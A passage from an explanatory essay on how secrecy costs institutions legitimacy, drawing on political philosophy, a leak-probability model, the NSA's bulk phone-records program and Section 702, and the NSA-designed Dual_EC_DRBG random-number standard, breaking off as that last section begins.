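# Legitimacy costs of secrecy in high-stakes technology governance

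## What legitimacy is and how secrecy can damage it

Governments and companies keep parts of their security and safety work secret, such as whom an intelligence agency watches, what a biodefense laboratory builds or how an AI developer tests its models for danger. This secrecy often protects people, but outsiders who discover it may stop trusting the institution responsible, challenge its powers in court or refuse to work with it. The legitimacy costs of secrecy are the losses of trust, legal authority, cooperation or freedom to act that an institution suffers because it kept something secret. Some arise while the secret is still kept, and others follow exposure, when the secret becomes known against the wishes of those who kept it.

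### Two senses of legitimacy

In its normative sense, legitimacy is the right to exercise power. A government has or lacks this right regardless of what its citizens think. In a democracy, the right usually depends on consent of some kind. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) describes it as a common view that political decisions are legitimate only if citizens authorize them. Secrecy is a problem on this view because citizens cannot authorize decisions they know nothing about.

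In the sociological sense, legitimacy is the belief among people affected by a body's power that it exercises that power rightly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) uses the word this way, following the sociologist Max Weber and the political theorist David Beetham, and distinguishes legitimacy from good performance. Social media companies gave far more people the means to publish and organize, but still faced a crisis of trust because the public asked what entitled a handful of firms to set the rules for speech. Abiri also cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people obey authorities partly because they regard the procedures as proper, not only because the outcomes suit them. Private companies are therefore as vulnerable to losing legitimacy as governments are.

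An agency can have sociological legitimacy without normative legitimacy, or the reverse. If it successfully hides an abuse, the public still believes in its right to exercise power, but it has lost that right. If the public discovers a harmless secret, the agency can lose trust even though it did nothing to deserve the loss. Polls can measure only sociological legitimacy. Court rulings bear on legal authority, which overlaps with normative legitimacy but does not determine it.

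### Deep and shallow secrets, rules and details

A secret is shallow when people know it exists but don't know its content, and deep when they don't know it exists. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance, but not what happened there, what happened is a shallow secret. It would be a deep secret if she didn't know about the meeting. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) adapts these terms to state secrets from the work of the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied them to private disputes.

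The difference matters because the employee who knows of the meeting can ask about it, complain, or decide that the matter is not worth pursuing, while the employee who doesn't know of it can do none of this, however vigilant she is. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust, although some, such as surprise parties, are unobjectionable.

For states, the line between deep and shallow secrets blurs because thousands of officials and millions of citizens may know different amounts about the same secret. Pozen therefore treats depth as a continuum with four measures: how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. A Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister would be a very deep secret if only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials knew of it. Telling a handful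 of Justice Department lawyers would make it much shallower, even though the number of insiders would hardly change, because those lawyers have a duty to enforce the law and would probably object. Depth also depends on how broadly the secret is described. Everyone knows that a president at war with terrorists is trying to defeat them, so no counterterrorism program is a deep secret at that level of generality, but a particular program may still astonish people.

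Shallow secrets can conceal illegal or potentially illegal acts by the government, as law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon pointed out in the *Washington University Law Review*. The public may know that an agency is withholding a file but have no way of learning that the file records a crime.

Secrets also differ in whether they hide a rule or an operational detail. A secret rule is a hidden law, legal interpretation, policy or standard that decides how people are treated. Operational detail is information about how a measure works in practice, such as a military target, a weapon design or a test question. A train passenger, for example, needs to know that riding without a ticket brings a fine, and how large the fine is, but she has no claim to know which trains the inspectors will board tomorrow. The inspectors' schedule is operational detail. If the railway doubled the fine for certain passengers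 under a policy it never published, that policy would be a secret rule. Either kind of secret can be deep or shallow. If a court announces that it has ruled on a surveillance power but withholds the ruling, the rule is a shallow secret.

Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, gives the strongest reason for treating secret deliberation and secret law differently. She separates secrecy about deliberation, factual information, law and court proceedings, and judges each by what it does. Private deliberation has advantages. James Madison later thought that the United States would never have adopted a constitution if the convention of 1787 had debated in public, because delegates would have felt bound to defend positions they had taken openly. But people cannot follow, contest or vote to change a law they cannot read, and Donohue doubts whether a system that hides its law counts as a legal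 system at all.

Her scheme also shows where the boundary is unclear. Advice to a minister is deliberation until officials start to act on it, and then it works as law. Keeping facts secret also does harm, because people whom the government has wronged cannot sue over conduct they never learn about. Internal protocols are hard to classify. The argument for making law public is largely that people must obey it, and a protocol binds only an agency's own staff. But a protocol that settles whose messages an analyst may open also decides how outsiders are treated, so it belongs with the rules, while the name of the person whose messages the analyst opens today is a detail.

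### When philosophers allow secrecy

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a smaller neighbor to make its own territory continuous. The state cannot announce its principle because the small states would unite against it, and Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign of injustice.

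The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* explains that the test can show that a maxim is wrong but not that it is right, since a maxim that passes may be wrong for some other reason. The test also applies to maxims rather than particular actions, which may still be kept secret. If police announced the date of a raid on a local mafia, the gang would leave beforehand, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The sensible reading is that the police must be able to defend in public the general principle of raiding criminal gangs without warning, but may keep the date secret. This is close to the distinction between rules and operational detail.

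A more awkward objection is that Kant's test favors powerful states. If the test for injustice is whether publicity would defeat a plan, a state strong enough to ignore all opposition can publish almost anything and pass. Kant avoids this problem only if the public in his test is ideal and rational, and its objections count whether or not it can act on them, but his examples do not fit that reading well.

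The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Some acts do good only as long as they stay rare, and he argued that these can be right when done in secret even if they would be wrong when done openly. He added that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret. His position is consistent, but it requires the public to trust an enlightened few without suspecting that they exist.

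Both philosophers were concerned with what could or should be public in principle, while Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, asked what officials must actually disclose. He argued that some policies a democracy may want will fail if they become public, yet accountability requires that the public know about them. His solution to this dilemma, as Mokrosinska reports it, is "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Officials keep the content secret, but they admit that they are doing so and give their reasons, so that citizens can debate whether the secrecy is necessary. Citizens need enough information for that debate to be meaningful, and Thompson conceded that the limited information they receive may be too little for a valid authorization.

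Mokrosinska rejects necessity as a justification for secrecy, even when the public has debated that justification. Two of her cases show how governments use it. The British government withheld the minutes of the March 2003 Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq, saying that ministers must be able to challenge each other in private. The Polish government cited national security in refusing to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory.

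She argues that political authority rests on principles that can be stated in advance and that limit what officials may do. Necessity is not such a principle, because whatever emergencies a legislature lists, the executive can say that a new and unforeseen danger requires it to go beyond the list, and each exception makes the next one easier. Since a power without stable limits is not authority, she concludes, necessity cannot confer authority on a secret. In the British case, ministers blocked release with a veto meant for exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner, who oversees access to official records, observed that they were already vetoing most orders to release Cabinet minutes, and warned that if they continued, the public could hardly expect to learn of the most important Cabinet discussions in less than 30 years.

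It can, however, vindicate one, a term Mokrosinska borrows from the philosopher David Owen. An act is vindicated if the community, looking back and taking the moral harms into account, would not regret it. The act remains unjustified, but people are still glad that someone did it. This describes a common reaction to wartime secrets, but it is of little use to an official who has to decide today, because the community can only make that judgment in hindsight.

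Necessity may also be less lawless than Mokrosinska maintains. Much secrecy has nothing to do with emergencies, and a legislature can decide in advance that troop positions stay secret until the troops have moved. She allows for this by offering other grounds on which a secret may be legitimate. A directive from a proper authority binds people because of who issued it, whatever its content, so it can in principle bind them even when they do not know the content. The authority must still respect rights and remain open to democratic control. People cannot demand control over something they do not suspect exists, so only shallow secrets, not deep ones, can have democratic authority. Her example of a deep secret is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. In practice her position is close to Thompson's, since both require officials to admit that the secret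 exists.

### How exposure does harm

A body can lose standing in several ways when its secret comes out. These are worth distinguishing because openness would have prevented only some of the losses.

Revealing a secret may damage a government's legitimacy because people object to the policy that was hidden. If people object to secret prisons, they will object however they learn of them, and a government that announced the prisons would have faced the same anger sooner. The policy causes more of this loss of legitimacy than the secrecy does.

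The concealment may also offend people, even those who would have accepted the policy. This is worse when the secret is deep, meaning that its existence is also hidden. Someone who had a plausible claim to the information but no chance to ask for it can say, as Scheppele put it, that the secret amounts to fraud. Hiding a secret's existence also suggests embarrassment or bad faith, even if there was none.

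When a secret is exposed, the public may learn that officials lied when they denied it. People are then less likely to believe those officials' later denials, even true ones. Officials can avoid lying by refusing to confirm or deny, but an attentive listener can infer from the refusal that there may be something to find.

Secrecy may damage the legitimacy of overseers as well as the body they oversee. Most secret programs rely on delegated oversight, in which a court, committee, regulator or auditor has access and checks the work on the public's behalf. If the overseers knew of the program and approved it, critics can call them captured, and if they did not know, their oversight looks ineffective. Either way, the public has less reason to accept their word about anything else they check. This may be the most serious loss for a government that cannot publish the details, because it has no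 other assurance to offer.

Last, suspicion spreads to the same body's other work. If a laboratory hides one dangerous experiment, its neighbors will doubt its reports on the others, and outside scientists may hesitate to join even its sound projects.

### How likely a secret is to come out

None of these losses occurs if the secret holds. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a simple model of the chance that it does not. He built it to test conspiracy theories such as the faked moon landing, but it applies to any secret that many people share:

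L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the probability that at least one insider has leaked within t years, N is the number of insiders, and p is the chance that any one of them leaks in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N stay silent for a year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one leaks. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of leaks and accumulates it over t years. If p is four in a million, a secret has about a 4% chance of leaking within ten years if 1,000 people share it, and about a 68% chance if 30,000 do.

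The original paper contained an error that does not affect these figures. Grimes had used the same formula for cases in which the number of insiders shrinks as they die. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the resulting curves fell over time. A cumulative probability cannot fall, because that would mean exposed secrets became secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the product of rate and time with an integral for such cases. When the number of insiders is constant, the integral reduces to the formula above.

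The formula also treats a yearly probability as if it were a rate, which the correction did not change. Since a probability cannot exceed one, L can never pass 63% in the first year, even with millions of insiders. Multiplying the yearly chances of silence directly gives 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), which yields 4% and 70% for the two examples, close to the formula's results at this scale.

The value of p is a far weaker part of the model. Grimes estimated it from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. Four in a million comes from the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. For that case, Grimes counted the National Security Agency's entire staff of 30,000 as insiders and took six years as the time to exposure. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the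 same number. The third case, misleading forensic work at the Federal Bureau of Investigation, gives a p about sixty times higher. With that value, a secret known to 1,000 insiders would have an 89% chance of leaking within ten years instead of 4%.

Grimes's estimate of p rests on three secrets that were all exposed, and nobody can count the secrets that were kept. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this objection and adds that three such dissimilar cases cannot support a general rate. Grimes concedes that the selection may push p too high, but replies that his headcounts push it too low, since far fewer than 30,000 people can have known of the surveillance and a smaller N would give a larger p. Both points are fair, and the data don't show which effect is larger. Because p was calculated per employee rather than per person who knew the secret, applying it to a group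 of 1,000 who all know a secret will understate the risk of exposure.

The model covers leaks by insiders but ignores discovery by journalists, courts or foreign governments. It also treats all insiders alike, whereas according to Pozen a few lawyers with a duty to object can matter more than many loyal officers. The model is close to useless for forecasting leaks from a particular program. It is more helpful as a reminder that the risk grows with time and headcount, and that a small yearly chance of a leak per person can add up to a large overall risk.

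### An illustrative rule for deciding

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, puts the harm and the likelihood together. Secrecy pays only if

V > q × (E − D)

where V is the security value of keeping the secret, q is the chance of exposure, E is the loss if the secret comes out against the keeper's wishes, and D is the loss if the keeper discloses it voluntarily. The difference between E and D leaves out whatever anger the content would have caused anyway. What remains is the extra damage from concealment, false denials, discredited overseers and spreading suspicion. If that extra damage is 50 on some common scale, a secret with a 4% chance of exposure must be worth more than 2, and one with a 68% chance must be worth more than 34.

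A purely self-interested keeper would add to the left side the benefit of avoiding criticism if the secret never comes out. The rule deliberately omits this benefit because avoiding criticism has no security value. The rule also doesn't measure legitimacy in the normative sense. By this calculation, a secret rule that nobody ever discovers does its keeper no harm, but it may still wrong everyone subject to it.

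A keeper also cannot adjust the terms one at a time. Cutting the number of insiders lowers q, but it makes the secret deeper, and a deeper secret is likely to cause more offense if it comes out. Announcing that a program exists while withholding its operational detail may raise q by inviting questions, but it lowers E because nobody can then complain of having had no chance to ask.

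## The NSA's secret collection of phone records

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. For more than four years it did so on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court), which approves intelligence surveillance in closed proceedings, approved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law. The public learned of this in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists. The documents also described many other programs, which caused some of the costs that people blame on the phone records program.

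### How the program worked

Section 215 allowed the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to obtain business records relevant to an authorized investigation, such as a suspect's car rental receipts. But certain phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their customers' call records every day under FISA court orders, which the court renewed about every ninety days. The records included the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what the callers said. The orders also forbade the companies to reveal that the orders existed.

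The legal case for the collection depended on the word "relevant". The government argued that the complete set of phone records was relevant to terrorism investigations because analysts could not find a terrorist's unknown contacts without searching all of it. The court accepted this argument, even though almost every record concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest public account of the searches. The board is an independent, bipartisan agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, and it had access to classified material. An analyst began with a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated NSA officials first had to determine that there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organization.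 The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third hop).

To show how fast such a search grows, the board assumed that each number has 75 new contacts. The first hop then brings in 75 numbers, the second 75² = 5,625, and the third 75³ = 421,875. On the same assumption, the roughly 300 seeds the NSA searched in 2012 would bring in more than 120 million numbers. The real total was probably lower, because people who call each other tend to share contacts and NSA technicians could remove very heavily used numbers.

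In 2012 the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search that database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even with numbers that nobody suspected of a link to terrorism, and the court's orders did not require an audit trail. The suspicion test, which government lawyers called the cornerstone of the program's safeguards, applied only to the first search.

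### Why this was a secret rule

Few people argued that the NSA should have published the phone numbers it searched on a given day, which were operational detail. The interpretation of "relevant", however, was a secret rule, because it determined what the government could collect about every customer of the phone companies concerned. No one could have learned from the public text of Section 215 that the FBI's power to request business records allowed the NSA to collect the nation's phone records in advance.

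For most of the program's life, the court had not written down its legal reasoning. The government's 2006 application relied heavily on a 2004 opinion that approved the bulk collection of internet records under another provision. On August 29, 2013, twelve weeks after the program was exposed, Judge Claire Eagan issued the first opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the collection of phone records. Until then, the court's orders had set detailed rules for handling the records, but even officials with every clearance had no judge's explanation of why the law permitted collecting them.

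The secret was not entirely deep, because some outsiders came to know that it existed. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was assembling a vast database of domestic calls, although two of the companies it named denied having supplied records. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that the government had secretly reinterpreted the Patriot Act and that when Americans found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." A shallow secret is supposed to allow outsiders to ask for what is hidden, and *The New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for the interpretation, but they lost. Condon recounts in *Illegal Secrets* (2014) that a federal court ruled in 2012 that the government's alleged bad faith in misleading Congress about the law's scope had no bearing on whether it could keep its reading secret.

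### The exposure

At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and added, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was false, but classification rules prevented him from saying so. He later said he had sent Clapper the question a day in advance and given him a chance to amend the answer afterwards.

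*The Guardian* published its first article on June 5, based on a court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' records. The government soon confirmed the program. Clapper told NBC that he had replied in the "least untruthful" manner he could, and later that month he apologized to the committee for his answer, calling it clearly erroneous. He could have offered to answer in a closed session, which would have aroused some suspicion but would not have given critics a filmed denial to compare with the court order.

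President Barack Obama defended the surveillance as "under very strict supervision by all three branches of government". This was largely true. The FISA court had renewed the orders for seven years, the intelligence committees knew of the program, and Congress had twice extended Section 215 while it was running. But some representatives voted to extend Section 215 in 2011 without knowing how the government used it, because the House Intelligence Committee did not pass on a classified summary that the administration had supplied for all members to read before the vote.

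Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, thought Obama's defense revealed a worse problem than the one it answered. His Federation of American Scientists essay, *Secret Surveillance and the Crisis of Legitimacy*, appeared within days of the first articles and compared them with the scandal of December 1974, when Seymour Hersh revealed an earlier domestic surveillance program in *The New York Times*. Congress responded to Hersh's revelations by investigating and then creating intelligence committees and a surveillance court. It could not repeat that remedy in 2013 because the committees and the court already existed and had signed off on the program, so the exposure discredited them along with the NSA.

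Aftergood also listed times when the overseers and the agencies could have disclosed more. In 2010 the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office agreed to declassify FISA court opinions that contained important rulings of law, but they released none. In 2012 the House Judiciary Committee voted 19–10 against requiring unclassified reports on a related surveillance power, and the Senate rejected similar proposals. He thought the court was the least culpable of the three branches, since it can act only on what the executive requests and within the authority Congress has granted.

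His essay offered a diagnosis but came too early to draw on evidence of what the public came to think of the overseers. Later findings gave the diagnosis some support. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the FISA court normally heard only the government's side and that its appeals court had issued two decisions since 1978. Former judges told the board that they were comfortable hearing one side in cases about individual suspects, but would have made better decisions about new programs if someone had argued against the government. The board was itself a poor example of delegated oversight, since it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012 and its chairman took office one week before *The Guardian*'s first article.

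### The loss of legal authority

Before June 2013, the program was almost impossible to challenge in court. A person must show some injury to sue, and nobody could prove that the NSA held their records. In February 2013, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law for this reason. The leaked order solved this problem for the ACLU, which was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the order. The ACLU sued within a week.

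Federal courts at first disagreed about whether the program was legal. According to Condon's article, one found in December 2013 that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and another upheld it eleven days later. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the program had no adequate basis in Section 215, for four reasons. The records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them. They were collected in such bulk that they could be called "relevant" only by giving the word a circular and unlimited meaning. The companies had to supply new records each day, but the statute concerned records they already held. Finally, the statute allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records.

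Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from this conclusion. They considered the government's reading reasonable, and many FISA court judges had agreed with it. Defenders also argued that Congress had adopted the interpretation by extending Section 215 without changing it. The majority replied that re-enactment cannot override a text's plain meaning, and that treating it as consent here would leave the public unable to know the law or hold representatives responsible for it. The majority found no bad faith or intentional misuse by officials. The NSA had broken the court's rules a number of times, but the board attributed this to the program's size and complexity.

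In May 2015 a federal appeals court reached the same result in *ACLU v. Clapper*. It called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" and declined to infer that Congress had approved an interpretation that many of its members, and the public, did not know about. The court ruled only on the statute and did not decide whether the program was constitutional. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection. Phone companies would keep their own records, and the NSA could request only those within two hops of a number that the FISA court had approved. The act also required the government to publish significant FISA court opinions, at least in summary, and allowed the FISA court to hear from outside lawyers in cases that raised new legal questions.

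Secrecy explains only part of this defeat, because the text of Section 215 would have been just as weak a basis for the program if the government had announced it in 2006. Secrecy let the NSA run a large program for seven years on a weak interpretation that no opponent could challenge. This suited the agency, but secrecy also kept the government from openly asking Congress for a statute that clearly authorized the collection, because the request would have revealed the program.

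### Opinion polls

The exposure had a clear but moderate effect on public opinion. In October 2010 the Pew Research Center found that 47% of Americans worried more that antiterrorism policies did too little to protect the country, while 32% worried more that these policies restricted civil liberties too much. In July 2013 the figures were 35% and 47%. Support for the government's collection of phone and internet data fell more slowly. Pew found 50% in favor and 44% against in July 2013, and 40% in favor and 53% against in January 2014.

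These polls are a rough measure of sociological legitimacy. Their questions covered phone and internet data together, and none separated anger at the surveillance from anger at its concealment. In the months between the two surveys, newspapers also published more stories from Snowden's documents, including reports that the NSA had spied on allied leaders and weakened an encryption standard. An older poll suggests that the collection alone did not appall most people. When *USA Today* published its story in 2006, an overnight poll of about 500 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* found that 63% considered the program an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. Other polls that month, with different wording, found narrow majorities against it.

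### Reading and searching

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board expected bulk collection to make people more cautious, since a journalist's source or a member of a controversial group has reason to fear a government record of every call. The board did not try to measure this effect, but two studies looked for a similar one online.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average views fell by roughly 20% after June 2013, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same change. However, some decline would have happened anyway,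 because the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 had drawn readers to articles about terrorism. Monthly totals also cannot show who stopped reading or why.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), used Google's public index of search volume for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the American government, then compared the riskier terms with the others before and after June 2013. Searches for the riskier terms fell by about 2%. This comparison is better than Penney's because a general change in internet use would affect both groups of terms. However, the effect is small, and Google's index measures relative popularity rather than the number of searches.

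Both studies are consistent with the view that news of surveillance led some people to avoid sensitive subjects. These people were probably reacting mostly to news about the NSA's access to internet companies, not its collection of phone records. Openness would not have prevented the effect, because a person who avoids a search that the government may see would also have avoided it if the government had announced the monitoring in advance. Secrecy could increase the effect only by leaving people to guess at the program's limits, so that they avoid more than they need to. Neither study was designed to test that.

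### The European rulings

In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which in October 2015 struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement that more than 4,000 companies used to transfer personal data from the EU to the United States. In July 2020 the same court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield. It found that American surveillance law did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to enforce their rights in court. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for continuing to send Europeans' data to the United States.

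These are among the largest measurable costs of the affair, and they fell mostly on companies that had been ordered to keep quiet. They had little to do with phone records, since the law at issue was mainly Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress had passed in public in 2008. Snowden's documents prompted Schrems's complaint, but by 2020 the court could rely largely on published law and official statements. The court objected to the surveillance powers and the lack of a legal remedy, so earlier disclosure would probably have brought the same conflict sooner.

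### What the leaks cost security

American officials argued that the exposure did grave harm. In January 2014 Clapper told the Senate that Snowden was responsible for the "most massive and most damaging theft of intelligence information in our history". In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with programs affecting Americans' privacy. Clapper estimated that same year that the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Outsiders cannot check these claims because the government has kept most of its evidence of damage classified, but foreign targets plausibly changed their habits when they learned how the NSA operated.

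After the first articles, officials said that the NSA's surveillance programs had helped to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots, but this claim is much weaker for the phone records program alone. Senators pressed the agency's director, Keith Alexander, that October, and he conceded that the phone records had been decisive in perhaps one or two. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation. The records mostly duplicated what the FBI found by other means, or confirmed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

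The board knew of one case in seven years in which the program had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect, and that suspect was not planning an attack. Officials had publicly cited the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, as the program's success. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but held that the collection had been unlawful. It added that the classified record did not support any impression officials had given that the program was important to his case.

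The narrower program that replaced bulk collection in 2015 was created by open legislation, but it proved little more useful. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had received under the new law, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold, and in early 2019 it stopped using the program. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the bureau to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The legal authority for the program expired in March 2020. The board did find that Congress had authorized this program, whereas it had found in 2014 that the first had no such authorization.

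### The survival of Section 702

Section 702, the other program that dominated the news in June 2013, has lasted far longer. It lets the NSA and other agencies compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including what they say to people in the United States. Congress renewed it in 2018 and again in 2024, after Snowden had revealed how the agencies used it. The oversight board judged the program valuable and its core lawful in a second report in 2014. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

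Support has since become less secure. Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, and Republican defections defeated renewals of five years and of 18 months. Congress instead passed two short extensions, the second by 261 votes to 111 in the House, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. As part of the bargaining, Wyden obtained a guarantee that the government would declassify a secret FISA court opinion within 15 days of the extension, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). A further extension failed in the House on June 11, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

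The lapse has not stopped the surveillance. The FISA court approves the program a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until the current approval expires on March 17, 2027. In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the main dispute is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The bureau reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, after Congress had tightened the rules.

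Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse of Democratic support mainly to President Donald Trump's choice of a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, so it would be a stretch to blame the lapse on the secrecy exposed in 2013. Unlike the phone records program, Section 702 produced intelligence that officials could point to, and its text openly authorized the surveillance of foreigners without individual warrants. The most damaging dispute over Section 702 has been about searches for Americans, who are not its stated targets.

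### Whether openness would have avoided the trouble

In February 2014 Clapper told *The Daily Beast* that the government should have disclosed the phone records program right after the 2001 attacks and explained why it was necessary and what safeguards it had. If it had, he said, "We wouldn't have had the problem we had." His view is significant because he had strong reason to defend the secrecy, having earlier denied the program's existence to the Senate.

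The favorable poll of 2006 and how long Section 702 has lasted suggest that he was partly right. Disclosure would also have given away little. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board argued that the government can debate the purpose and framework of a domestic intelligence program in public while keeping particular operations secret. It noted that officials had already described how the National Counterterrorism Center handles personal data, and that this had not harmed the center's work. A terrorist who learned that the NSA collected phone records might have avoided the phone, but the records had seldom helped find terrorists.

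Clapper assumed, however, that an informed public would have accepted the same program. Soon after the attacks, a frightened public might well have. But by 2006, or at either of the later extensions, members of Congress could have asked which plots the records had helped to stop, and the honest answer would have been none. When they finally debated the program openly, they chose a narrower one. If the NSA had been candid, it might therefore have lost bulk collection years earlier, but it would have kept more of its credibility, and by the board's account the country would have been no less safe.

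## The weakened random-number standard and trust in NIST

The documents Snowden leaked also damaged trust in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the US Department of Commerce that now houses the government's AI testing center. NIST publishes technical standards, including methods of encryption. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had planted a weakness in one of these standards, a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. Few people seem to have relied on that method, but the news made cryptographers doubt NIST's other standards too.

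### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, usually a very large number, and anyone who can guess the key can read the message. Computers therefore need numbers that nobody else can predict. They collect a little true randomness from physical events and use it as the secret starting value for a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed procedure that produces a long stream of numbers. The procedure can be public, but the generator's internal state, from which it computes all later numbers, must stay secret. Some of the numbers become keys, and the computer sends others openly when it sets up a connection. An eavesdropper can therefore usually see some of the numbers, but if the generator is sound, they don't help her predict the rest.

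Most programmers cannot judge the quality of a random-number generator, so they take one from a standards body. The law charges NIST with setting standards for federal computer systems outside national security, but companies and foreign governments also adopted its work. The law also requires NIST to consult the NSA, which employs far more cryptographers. The NSA helps protect American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, and these two jobs can conflict.

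### The hidden relation between two constants

Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, which means adding the point to itself repeatedly. But someone who sees Q and a multiple of Q has no practical way to find the multiplier.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the generator works and how to break it. The generator multiplies Q by its current state, s, takes the first coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 bits and releases the remaining 30 bytes as output. It then multiplies P by s, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the next state.

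Now suppose that an eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. She sees one full output, tries the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recovers the point sQ. She then multiplies it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so an attacker who knows sP can calculate every number the generator will produce from then on, including those used as secret keys.

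Such a d always exists, but if a public random procedure had produced the constants, nobody could feasibly find d. A designer who picks d first and uses it to calculate one constant from the other already knows it, and nobody else can tell from the constants that this was done.

### How the method became a standard

The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG, but the public drafts did not identify the agency as the source. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that it could have come from an open procedure instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered.

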